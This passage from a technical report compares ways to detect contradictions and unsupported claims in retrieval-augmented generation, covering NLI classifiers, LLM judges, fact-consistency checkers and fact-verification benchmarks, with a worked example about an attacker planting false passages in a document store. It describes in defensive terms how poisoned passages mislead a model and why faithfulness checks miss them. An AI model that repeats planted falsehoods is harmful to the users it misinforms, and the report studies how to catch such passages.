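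Semnani and colleagues also used CLAIRE to help build WikiCollide, a set of 955 hand-labelled facts, of which 331 contradict something else in Wikipedia. Their main measure is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would score 50%. CLAIRE with GPT-4o scored 75.1%, and a single search followed by a single call to GPT-4o scored 73.0%. The extra searching gained little, but WikiCollide is a poor test of search because Semnani and colleagues first discarded every fact for which a simpler search had found no contradicting text, so the set excludes the hardest cases.

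### NLI classifiers

The traditional tool for the second step is an NLI classifier, a fairly small language model that processes two texts together, a premise followed by a hypothesis. For passage A in the Arden Bridge example, the premise could be "The Arden Bridge opened in 1974" and the hypothesis "The Arden Bridge opened in 1981".

The classifier gives a score z to each of three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

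P(label) = exp(z_label) / (exp(z_entailment) + exp(z_neutral) + exp(z_contradiction))

If the scores for passage A were −1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and 3 for contradiction, the probabilities would be 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. A system that flags pairs with a contradiction probability above 70% would flag this one.

In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared two other ways to turn the probabilities into a verdict. The first flags a pair if contradiction is the most probable label, and the second flags it if contradiction is more probable than entailment. If the probabilities are 5% for entailment, 60% for neutral and 35% for contradiction, only the second rule flags the pair. The second rule can therefore wrongly flag competing passages, for which neutral is the right label.

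Most of the detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested gave different results when the two texts were swapped, even though a contradiction between two statements holds in both directions. The researchers therefore averaged the results over both orders.

NLI classifiers learn from large sets of labelled sentence pairs. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia et al., 2025) names SNLI, MNLI and ANLI as the usual sets and points out that their isolated sentences are much simpler than real documents. To make MNLI, crowdworkers read a line of text and wrote three sentences about the situation in it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The two sentences in a pair are therefore always about the same situation, but the hardest part of comparing two passages from a real document store is often establishing whether they are.

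### Language models as judges

A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. The instructions in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), for example, define a conflict as two sentences about the same specific fact that cannot both be true at the same time. The model can use what it learned in training, such as the fact that London is in England, and read the text around each statement. It can also write out its reasons for a person to check.

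The drawback is that a threshold no longer gives much control. Zahweh and colleagues' system ignored any conflict that its judge, GPT-4o-mini, reported with a confidence below 0.40. But on two standard test sets, GPT-4o-mini gave every conflict it reported a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never changed a verdict.

The wording of the instructions has more effect, though not always the intended one. Zahweh and colleagues wrote a second prompt that required a contradiction to involve the same entity, period and attribute, with mutually exclusive values, which is close to the checklist in the previous section. They meant it to be stricter than their first prompt, but it flagged 49% of the neutral pairs in SICK, a set of simple sentence pairs, compared with about 13% for the first. The second prompt's recall also fell from 86.3% to 52.0% as the new passage grew from one claim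 to six, because the format made the model compare only one pair of claims.

Some systems use both kinds of classifier to save money. In Mantravadi and colleagues' pipeline, an NLI classifier called bart-large-mnli goes first. GPT-4o then examines the pairs that the classifier labels as contradictions, along with those on which its confidence is 70% or less. The final score weights each verdict by its confidence p:

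s = (p_NLI · l_NLI + p_LLM · l_LLM) / (p_NLI + p_LLM)

Here l is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise, and the pipeline flags the pair if s is above 0.5. When the two disagree, the pipeline follows the one with higher confidence.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Cheng and colleagues had a language model write short texts that supported different answers to the same question. The table gives results for their largest NLI classifier under both decision rules and for three language models of the time.

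| Detector | Precision, sentences | Recall, sentences | Precision, paragraphs | Recall, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, contradiction most probable | 96.8% | 71.9% | 98.9% | 62.5% |
| NLI, contradiction beats entailment | 86.0% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | 91.8% | 65.6% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97.2% | 73.4% | 98.3% | 74.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.4% | 20.4% | 95.7% | 24.3% |

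The test favours the looser NLI rule, which appears to do best here. In every pair that counted as non-conflicting, both texts supported the same answer. The test therefore had no pairs of merely competing answers, which a good detector should leave alone and on which the looser rule would make the most mistakes. Some of the pairs that counted as conflicts may also have been merely competing answers. When people checked 200 of the pairs, 8% of the labels were wrong, mostly because the question had more than one right answer, as with "Who was the president of the United States?", where the answer depends on the date.

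Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of facts on which two paragraphs disagreed. GPT-4 recognised 70.6% of the conflicts when the paragraphs differed on one fact and 98.0% when they differed on two, so a planted passage that changes only one detail is harder to catch than one that is wrong throughout.

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, gave models a whole set of documents at once and asked whether it contained a contradiction. Checking the documents in pairs would take many more calls to the model, since 20 documents form 190 pairs. Claude 3 Sonnet did best when told to reason step by step, with a precision of 95.1% and a recall of 56.6%. Without that instruction, its recall was 29.6%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same instruction cut recall from 53.5% to 19.8%. Because 62.5% of the sets contained a contradiction, a program that always answered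 yes would be right 62.5% of the time, and the best accuracy was not far above that, at 71.0%.

All the models in that test missed far more contradictions than they falsely reported. Sami and colleagues saw the reverse when they asked Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick to list every contradiction within a document. Recall was above 90%, but precision was below 14%. The two tasks differ in several ways, but asking for a list may well encourage a model to report contradictions that aren't there.

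Newer models do better when they judge one pair at a time and can read the surrounding text. Sami and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the candidate pairs from their search, first as clauses without context and then with the five clauses before and after each clause. They compared it with DeBERTa, a common NLI classifier.

| Classifier | Government policies: found, of 100 | False alarms | University regulations: found, of 50 | False alarms |
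|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 62 | 41 | 38 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1, clauses only | 81 | 29 | 43 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1, with surrounding text | 76 | 5 | 43 | 6 |

Most of the false alarms disappeared because policies often state a general rule in one clause and the exception in the next. The surrounding text also shows whom a rule covers, and a rule for faculty can't contradict a different rule for other staff. In *LiveFact* (2026), a test on recent news, GPT-5.2 rejected 83.2% of the 1,390 claims that the evidence contradicted, and nearly all its misses came from excessive caution.

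Researchers or models wrote most of the contradictions in these tests, and the style of such contradictions can make them recognisable. Banerjee and Usbeck showed this on older benchmarks by replacing every query with the same average query, so the learned part of the score could depend only on the stored passage. Their method still kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over plain similarity search, which means it had mostly learned what a made-up contradiction looks like.

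A small test in *eTracer* (2026), using 24 contradictions from real text, supports the same conclusion. The best ordinary NLI classifier was right 42% of the time, and the much larger language model Qwen3-235B was right 33% of the time. Classifiers given extra training on constructed contradictions scored between 0% and 4%.

### Typical errors

Numerical differences account for 54.7% of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide, and almost half of those are off by just one, often in a date. A detector that ignores small differences will miss these, but one that flags every difference will also flag harmless rounding, as CLAIRE sometimes did. In Zahweh and colleagues' test, the pairs that GPT-4o-mini missed were typically identical except for one name or number. The model often mentioned the difference in its written reasoning but then dismissed it as immaterial.

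Cheng and colleagues found nearly the opposite. GPT-4 recognised 79.6% of conflicts when one text was a lightly edited copy of the other, and 68.5% when the two were worded separately. This may be because their task included the question that both texts answered, which would indicate the detail that mattered. A system that checks passages as they arrive doesn't have such a question.

Implicit conflicts are another weak point. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) defines a conflict as explicit if noticing it takes at most one step of inference, and implicit if it takes at least two. On real Wikipedia passages, Zahweh and colleagues' judge caught 75.2% of explicit contradictions but only 53.6% of contradictions that required reasoning. MOSAIC caught a slightly higher share of implicit errors (8 of 11) than explicit ones (25 of 39), but the difference could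 easily be chance.

Sometimes two documents contradict each other only when combined with a third. In an example from Gokul and colleagues, a family spends every winter holiday in the tropics according to one document and goes skiing every winter according to another. Both can be true, but not if the family takes only one holiday a year, as a third document states. That document supplies the background knowledge K from the definition of contradiction, and a detector that compares texts two at a time can't use it. People also found these cases hard, recognising only 17 of the 40 they checked.

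More recent models still struggle with implicit conflicts, at least between a user's requests. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, describe a user who asks for a trip suited to a wife and children, then adds a late-night jazz show. Even when the instructions described such conflicts, GPT-5.5 recognised 11.7% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 40%. The best of 16 models, Kimi K2.6, reached 53.3%. These conflicts are looser than factual contradictions, since the parents could hire a babysitter. The low scores may therefore partly reflect models using a stricter definition of conflict than the paper's.

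Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and label unrelated text as contradictory. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) observed that bart-large-mnli gave both contradictions and unrelated text a contradiction probability of about 0.99. This may be because a classifier trained only on pairs about the same situation hasn't learned to handle unrelated pairs. Raising the threshold can't separate the two groups, since both score about 0.99. Giri and colleagues therefore scored answers on entailment alone, which is a form of support scoring.

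Running a similarity search first removes the most obviously unrelated text, but it leaves text on the same topic that neither supports nor contradicts a claim. In Zahweh and colleagues' test on FEVER, a standard set of claims paired with evidence, GPT-4o-mini flagged as contradictions 30.7% of the pairs with insufficient evidence and 11.3% of those whose evidence supported the claim. Adding a language model to check a classifier's result doesn't always help either. Under Mantravadi and colleagues' formula, an NLI classifier that is 99% confident of a contradiction overrides a GPT-4o judge that is 95% confident there is none, because 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) is about 0.51, just over half.

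### The four Arden Bridge passages

A good detector would return its label along with the stored fact and background knowledge it used to choose that label.

| Passage | Stored fact it should find | Correct verdict | Knowledge not in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened in 1981 | Opened in 1974 | Contradiction | A bridge first opens only once |
| B: Tom Reyes designed it | Lena Hart designed it | No contradiction, different answer | A bridge can have several designers |
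| C: toll of 5 dollars since March 2026 | Toll of 2 dollars in 2019 | No contradiction, different answer | Tolls change over time |
| D: cracks found in 2021 | None | Nothing to compare | A missing record doesn't mean that no inspection took place |

The only NLI label that fits B, C and D is "neutral", so an NLI classifier can't distinguish a rival answer from a new subject. For D, the search step has to report that it found nothing relevant. If it always passes on the nearest stored fact, the classifier may compare the cracks with the opening date, which bart-large-mnli might well label a contradiction.

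B is the hardest of the four to classify. "Lena Hart designed the Arden Bridge" and "Tom Reyes designed the Arden Bridge" differ only in a name, and neither specifies how many designers the bridge had, so both could be true. A classifier trained on pairs like those in MNLI may treat them as conflicting accounts of the same fact and report a contradiction.

A large language model has probably learned that engineers often design bridges together, which is enough to avoid that mistake. Its training can't establish whether this archive lists every designer, but the text around the stored fact might, for instance if it describes Hart as the head of a design team.

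## How fact-consistency checkers work

Passages B, C and D in the Arden Bridge example should all be labelled "neutral", so a contradiction detector lets them through. A fact-consistency checker doesn't, because it scores how well a reference supports a text. The score drops if the reference contradicts the text or doesn't cover it.

Researchers developed these checkers to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements in a model's output that its source doesn't support. A typical example is a summary that gives a date missing from the article. In a RAG system, the retrieved passages are the source and the model's answer is the text to check, so the same tool works with little change. However, it normally compares answers with passages rather than passages with a document store.

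### Faithfulness and truth

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a comparison of low-compute detection methods, uses an earlier survey's distinction between faithfulness to a given source and factuality, which is accuracy about the world. A statement can have either one without the other. Suppose the Arden Bridge opened in 1974, but the source, passage A, gives 1981. An answer of "1981" is then faithful but false, while "1974" is true but unfaithful.

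The second case follows from the usual rule. As Do Rosario and Atef (2026) put it in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, a claim that is true but doesn't follow from the document counts as not supported. An operator who wants answers to come from the company's own documents needs that rule, because a model that guesses correctly once may not do so again.

*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts two kinds of faithfulness failure separately. An answer can contradict the source, for instance by giving a different dose, or it can add a clinical claim that the source doesn't support. Omissions and refusals don't count as failures because the model has invented nothing, so a faithful answer can still be useless. *Orbit AI* (2026), which tests agents on questions about a company's records, notes the reverse case, where a response contains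 the expected values along with unsupported claims.

Measuring correctness requires a known correct answer. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) compares the statements in an answer with those in the correct one and counts the matches, unsupported extras and omissions. A live system has no known correct answer, but it always has the passages it retrieved, which is probably the main reason faithfulness to them became the standard thing to measure.

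### From claims to a score

Most checkers split the text into claims, find evidence for each claim, score how well the evidence supports it, and combine the scores. For example, "The Arden Bridge, designed by Lena Hart, opened in 1974 and carries 9,000 cars a day" contains three claims. If a checker scores the sentence without splitting it, it may accept an unsupported traffic figure because the evidence supports the other two claims.

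Let c₁ to cₙ be the claims and d₁ to dₘ the sentences of the source. One simple scheme scores each claim by its best supporting sentence and then takes the average:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ P(entailment | dⱼ, cᵢ)

If the source covers the designer and the date but not the traffic, the three maxima might be 0.98, 0.97 and 0.03, so S is 0.66. Because the scheme takes the maximum, one source sentence is enough to support a claim, but the scheme misses claims that follow only from two sentences together.

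A language model used as a scorer usually assigns labels. Under the instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for generating test questions about company documents, each supported claim earns one point and each partly supported claim earns half a point, and the total is divided by the number of claims. The bridge sentence would score 2/3. An average like this can hide a serious error. For example, an answer with nine correct claims and one invented dose scores 0.9. Some systems therefore accept a text only if every part of it is supported.

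The instructions also determine how strict the checker is. *WinSyn* tells the model to count common knowledge as supported even when no passage mentions it, so the model's parametric knowledge can affect a test that is supposed to be about the source. The instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people label summaries, are stricter: a sentence fails if it contradicts the source, adds information that the source lacks or makes an unsupported inference, and doubtful cases should also fail. The same answer could easily score quite differently under the two sets of instructions.

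### A short history

In 2019, Falke and colleagues found that NLI classifiers trained on the standard sentence pairs transferred poorly to summaries, partly because articles are much longer than the training sentences. SummaC, in 2022, got better results by comparing the article and summary sentence by sentence, and the formula above is its simplest version. TRUE, from the same year, provided a common benchmark for comparing such methods.

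SelfCheckGPT (2023) checks answers without a source text. It samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. This makes sense for a model answering from memory, whose fabrications tend to vary. It would do little against a poisoned passage, because a model that relies on the passage will give the same false answer every time.

FActScore, also from 2023, made claim splitting standard for long answers. It breaks an answer into atomic facts, each stating one thing, and reports the share that a trusted source supports. A single answer may contain dozens of facts, so the number of checks becomes a problem. MiniCheck (2024) addressed this with a small model that was trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims and roughly matched GPT-4 on the task. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page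 for MiniCheck's accompanying benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, running the whole benchmark could cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

### How accurate the best checkers are

LLM-AggreFact is still the main benchmark. It combines 11 datasets in which each item is a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets:

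balanced accuracy = ½ (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught)

In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) reported in *GauntletScore* that a system their company sells scored 79.5% on all 29,320 test claims, where guessing scores 50%. The best score already on the leaderboard, from nimble-v4-max, was also 79.5% after rounding, and the next four systems were within about a point. These five leaderboard systems, including Jev 1.13, are decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. The margin of error on GauntletScore's result is about one point either way, so the order of the top systems means very little.

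GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts and uses two decision models to answer questions about them. It adds a general-purpose frontier model unless the first two are confident that the source supports the claim. It counts evidence against a claim only if two of the models agree. Hobbs and Hinson don't name the three models, but they tested each one alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
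|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A alone | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B alone | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model alone | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The four totals are close, but model B misses a third of the unsupported claims, while the frontier model misses only a fifth. Do Rosario and Atef found a similar pattern with named models. On 495 claims from the benchmark's development set, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and the decision model Jev 1.13 scored 73.3%, which is well within the margin of error. But Jev marked 23.2% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, and GPT-6 Astra cost almost 9 dollars.

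Which model is better depends on which error does more harm. Hobbs and Hinson worry about false alarms, because reviewers who see too many of them stop paying attention. By contrast, Do Rosario and Atef think it is worse to approve an unsupported claim, because the reader then gets a hallucination that a checker has marked as supported. For a defence against poisoned passages, the second view seems right as long as false alarms are easy to resolve, but in a large collection they often aren't.

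Claim splitting helps most with long texts. One of the 11 datasets pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of its 558 summaries are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 33 of these, while decision model A, which checked each summary as a whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking one sentence at a time, which exposed a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. But GauntletScore's strictness also leads it to reject supported claims. On a dataset of Wikipedia claims, it kept only 71% of the supported ones, against 88% for model A. In a sample of its errors, it often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing.

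Some of the checkers' remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They used language models to find suspicious labels and then examined 344 items by hand. They judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. In one ambiguous case, a statement about the "Red Devils" was supported only if the reader knew this is a nickname for Manchester United.

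Correcting the labels moved MiniCheck from second to fifth out of nine models, behind several larger ones. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, had the best result on the cleaned set. It scored 88.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall for both labels, while MiniCheck scored 81.2. The gap was widest on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check, and Seo and colleagues narrowed it by training a small model on synthetic examples of that kind.

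Other benchmarks are suspiciously easy. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared the wording of hallucinated answers with that of reference answers, using only a count of shared words weighted by rarity. Given a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer from HaluEval, a popular benchmark, this method ranked them in the right order 98% of the time. A detector can therefore do very well on HaluEval by learning how made-up answers tend to be worded.

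The same doubt applies to detectors that use a model's internal activity. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a second model read the source and the answer, then predicts from that model's internal activity whether the source supports the answer. On RAGTruth, one of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, it ranks a random pair of supported and unsupported answers correctly 88% to 89% of the time. But Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, point out that a high score doesn't show that a detector uses the retrieved text at all. They propose testing detectors on the answer alone, since a detector that does just as well without the source isn't measuring whether the source supports the answer.

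Checkers also produce the hallucination rates that companies quote for their models. Vectara asks each model to summarise a set of articles and runs the summaries through its own checker, HHEM, which scores each one from 0 to 1 and counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. Newer models may add more when they summarise, but part of the difference could come from HHEM's errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a second checker that Vectara has since built. This checker shows a judge model other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations, which brings its results much closer to human judgement.

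### The treatment of neutral text

Both kinds of tool can use the same NLI classifier. They differ in which probability they examine and in the threshold t they apply to it:

- A contradiction detector flags a text if P(contradiction) > t.
- A support checker flags a text if P(entailment) < t.

Suppose passage B names Tom Reyes as the designer. The classifier compares it with the store and assigns probabilities of 3% to entailment, 90% to neutral and 7% to contradiction. With t at 50%, the support checker flags B but the contradiction detector does not. Both tools flag passage A because it has a low entailment probability and a high contradiction probability.

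LLM-AggreFact has only the labels "supported" and "not supported", so it can't measure how well a checker distinguishes claims the source contradicts from claims the source doesn't mention. Seo and colleagues likewise merged "contradictory" into "not attributable" wherever a dataset had three labels. A checker can therefore score high on these benchmarks even if it can't tell the two kinds of claim apart.

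In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) trained DeBERTa, the NLI classifier also used in the test on policy clauses, to label claims from a scientific research assistant as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. It labelled 17 of 137 contradicted claims (12%) and 29 of 89 unverifiable ones (33%) as supported. Contradictions may have been easier to catch partly because a language model had written many of the false claims by corrupting true ones. Even so, the error rate on unverifiable claims is a problem for support checkers, because catching those claims is all they add to a contradiction detector.

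### Answers copied from a poisoned passage

Suppose the retriever returns passage A and the model answers that the Arden Bridge opened in 1981. A faithfulness checker takes passage A as its reference, finds a sentence that states exactly this, and gives the answer a score close to 1. This score is correct because the checker only measures whether the passage supports the answer. For the same reason, an answer scores higher the more closely it copies the passage, even if the passage is poisoned.

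Giri and colleagues call this the "Security-Reliability Gap". To measure it, they altered the source documents for about 15 of 100 questions and had Llama 3.3 70B answer from the retrieved text. An NLI classifier then scored how well that text supported each answer. Using this score alone, they detected none of the poisoned cases. The sample is small, and a case counted as poisoned even if the altered document never reached the model, so the true detection rate might be somewhat above zero, but there is little reason to expect it to be high.

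The classifier's score also depended on the style of the answers. Qwen 3.5 35B tends to hedge, with openings such as "Based on the provided context", and this lowered the support scores of good answers. A hedged true answer can therefore score lower than a direct false one.

The result changes if the store becomes the reference and the retrieved passage becomes the text to check, because the reference no longer supports the false date. The table compares the two arrangements and includes a clean passage for contrast.

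| Claim | Does the retrieved passage support it? | Does the store contradict it? | Does the store support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: opened in 1981 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B: Tom Reyes designed it | Yes | No | No |
| C: toll of 5 dollars since March 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| D: cracks found in 2021 | Yes | No | No |
| Clean passage: opened in 1974 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first arrangement approves everything. With the store as the reference, a contradiction detector flags only A, while a support checker flags A, B, C and D. Flagging all four is correct if they are false, but the support checker would also flag them if they were true. It approves the clean passage because the store already contains what the passage states, so the passage gives the system no new information.

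The swap only works if the reference is independent of the passage. When new text goes straight into the collection, a search for evidence there will return the passage itself, or copies of it, as the best support. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question, and these would strongly support one another. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence for long answers, avoids this problem in its evaluation by checking claims against separate web evidence, so polluted retrieval can affect the answers but not the check.

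### Adding a knowledge graph

A system can also use both references, as *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) does for medical answers. Its example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The retrieved text seems to support the claim because it doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness linked to aspirin in such children, but a medical knowledge graph records the danger. An incomplete passage can make a false claim seem supported even if the passage hasn't been poisoned.

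MedRAGChecker first turns each claim into a triple of subject, relation and object. A small language model trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, or several of them together, estimates the probability p that the retrieved text entails the claim. Separately, the system looks for the subject and object in the graph and computes a plausibility score s from what it finds there. It then combines the two:

P* = σ(β · logit(p) + (1 − β) · logit(s))

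Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns a probability into a real number. σ turns the result back into a probability. The weight β sets how much the text counts. In the aspirin example, p is 0.93, s is 0.05 and P* is 0.18, so the system rejects the claim. β is therefore about 0.26, which gives the graph nearly three times the weight of the text.

That much weight is risky if the graph is incomplete, because a low s may mean either that the graph conflicts with the claim or that it barely covers the subject. Treating the second case like the first is the closed-world assumption again. The final version of MedRAGChecker therefore applies the formula only if p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3, and otherwise uses p alone. Both conditions held for about 12% of the claims that the system could link to the graph.

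Ji and colleagues tested DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for existing drugs, and BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies. DRKG covered 62.7% of the pairs of things named in the claims, and BioPortal covered 94.2%. With answers from the model Meditron3-8B, adding DRKG raised the share of claims labelled as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%, while the share with BioPortal and the restricted rule was 13.5%. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to false contradictions on claims that DRKG doesn't cover. That is plausible, but with answers from Med-Qwen2-7B, adding DRKG lowered the share from 20.7% to 10.4%. The graphs also use different scoring methods. DRKG's score depends on the distance between learned vectors and, before an adjustment for matching names, can't exceed 0.5 even for a fact that fits perfectly.

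Another reason for caution about the totals is that the share of claims labelled as supported rose for all three answer-writing models, even though the graph can only lower a claim's support under the restricted rule. Some other step in the system must also be changing the labels.

The human checks are more informative. When the graph changed a verdict, the change was right 72% of the time for drug side effects and 68% for treatments, but the graph made verdicts worse for 23% of general lifestyle claims. So a graph helps where it holds detailed knowledge. In a broader comparison, people agreed with 69.8% of the combined verdicts and 63.4% of the text-only verdicts. Ji and colleagues describe this sample as claims on which the two verdicts differ, but the percentages add up to more than 100%, so the sample must have included some claims on which the verdicts agree.

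MedRAGChecker would reject a claim like passage A if the graph held the correct date and gave the false one a low score. It offers no such protection against an unopposed claim. If a planted passage describes a side effect of a drug that is missing from the graph, the system falls back on the retrieved text, which fully supports the claim.

### A thousand passages and two perfect tools

Checkers' mistakes can obscure the difference between testing for contradiction and testing for support, so suppose that each kind of checker always classifies correctly whether the store supports a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A system receives 1,000 new passages, of which 50 are fabricated and 950 are honest. The store supports none of the fabricated passages and contradicts 20 of them. Of the honest passages, 300 lack support in the store, and 15 of those contradict it because the store is out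 of date or the writer made a mistake.

| Relation to the store | Fabricated | Honest | Contradiction detector | Support checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0 | 650 | Passes | Passes |
| Neither | 30 | 285 | Passes | Flags |
| Contradicted | 20 | 15 | Flags | Flags |
| Total flagged | | | 35 | 350 |

The support checker flags all 50 fabrications, so its recall is 100%. It also flags 300 of the 950 non-fabricated passages, which gives it a precision of 50/350 (14%) and a false-alarm rate of 300/950 (31.6%). The contradiction detector flags 20 of the 50 fabrications, so its recall is 40%. It wrongly flags only 15 passages, which gives it a precision of 20/35 (57%) and a false-alarm rate of 15/950 (1.6%).

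These figures depend heavily on how much the store covers. If the passages were breaking news, perhaps 900 of the 950 honest ones would report something the store lacks. The support checker would then flag 950 passages to catch the same 50 fabrications, a precision of 5.3%. Picking passages at random would give 5%. A support checker is most useful for subjects the store covers well and that change slowly, because unsupported passages are unusual there.

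The contradiction detector's results depend more on what the attacker writes. If the attacker had written all 50 fabrications to avoid the stored facts, the detector would flag only 15 passages, all of them honest. The support checker would still catch all 50 fabrications, with the same 300 false alarms.

In the original example, the two tools give different results for 315 passages: the 30 fabrications and 285 honest passages that the store neither supports nor contradicts. Fabrications make up 9.5% of this group, about twice their share of all passages, so being in the group is weak evidence that a passage is false. If the system discarded the group, it would lose 285 honest passages with information it doesn't have, and if it accepted the group, it would let in 30 false ones. A more accurate classifier can't help, because both tools already label all of these passages correctly.

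## Fact verification and the verdict "not enough information"

A fact-verification system takes a claim, searches a large document collection for evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. To check a new passage this way, an operator would treat its statement as the claim and the store as the collection. The 315 passages that the store neither supports nor contradicts would get the verdict "not enough information".

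### FEVER and the NLI labels

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the benchmark that most later work starts from. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia sentences, often deliberately changing the meaning. Annotators who hadn't seen the original sentence then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and marked any sentences that supported or refuted it. The first system for the task searched for pages and sentences that shared distinctive words with the claim, then passed the sentences to an NLI classifier. It chose the right verdict for 50.9% of claims, compared with 33% for guessing. When it also had to return the right evidence, it scored 31.9%.

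The verdicts "supported" and "refuted" roughly correspond to the NLI labels entailment and contradiction, but "not enough information" is a poor match for neutral. An NLI label describes the relation between two given texts, whereas FEVER's annotators used "not enough information" if no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. A single neutral sentence doesn't justify that verdict, because another page might support or refute the claim.

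The verdict "not enough information" depends on the search, and researchers disagree about how to score it when the search fails. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) treats it as correct whenever the retriever doesn't return the relevant article, even if the collection contains that article, in which case the verdict would be wrong in FEVER.

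Combining labels from several sentences also causes errors. The NLI system in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared only entailment with contradiction, so neutral evidence alone could not produce "not enough evidence". The system recognised 5% of the 1,025 claims with that label. For one clinical claim, the evidence was 97% neutral, but the system answered "support" because the remainder leaned towards entailment. Three language models got that claim right.

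FEVER also differs from NLI practice in how it treats background knowledge. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence that calls her Colombian. A crowdworker writing NLI pairs might well call this a contradiction, but FEVER's annotators were instructed to choose "not enough information" because people can hold two citizenships. This report would therefore class the two nationalities as competing.

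The benchmark doesn't follow this rule everywhere. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) describes a claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The benchmark labels the claim "refuted" because a passage calls the film science fiction. A film can be both, so a model that answers "not enough information" is marked wrong for what is arguably the better answer.

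### AVeriTeC's fourth verdict

FEVER's claims are artificial. *AVeriTeC* (2023) instead collects 4,568 real-world claims, with evidence from the web written as questions and answers. It also adds the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a speaker who claimed in November 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

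These figures don't contradict each other. The verdict covers two different situations: sources that disagree, and a claim that relies on a favourable selection of facts. No NLI label matches this verdict, because it depends on several pieces of evidence at once. The judge instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) are narrower and require evidence both for and against the claim, with nothing else that resolves the conflict.

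The stored record and passage A would together count as conflicting evidence on the claim that the Arden Bridge opened in 1974. Passage B wouldn't create a conflict over the claim that Lena Hart designed the bridge, because naming Tom Reyes doesn't refute that claim.

Early systems rarely got the two least common verdicts right, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports near-zero scores for "conflicting evidence", which was the label for fewer than 7% of the training claims. In the 2025 competition, which allowed only open models on a single GPU, the winner scored 33.17% on a measure that counts a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. Of the 1,000 test claims, 4.2% were labelled "not enough evidence" and 1.7% "conflicting evidence", so a system that never gave either verdict would get only 5.9% of the claims wrong as a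 result. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that in a similar competition for claims with images, every system still scored close to zero on both verdicts.

### Current models and missing evidence

Newer models do much better when they receive the annotators' evidence and only have to judge it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave four models AVeriTeC claims whose correct verdict was neither "supported" nor "refuted", and counted how often they chose one of those two anyway.

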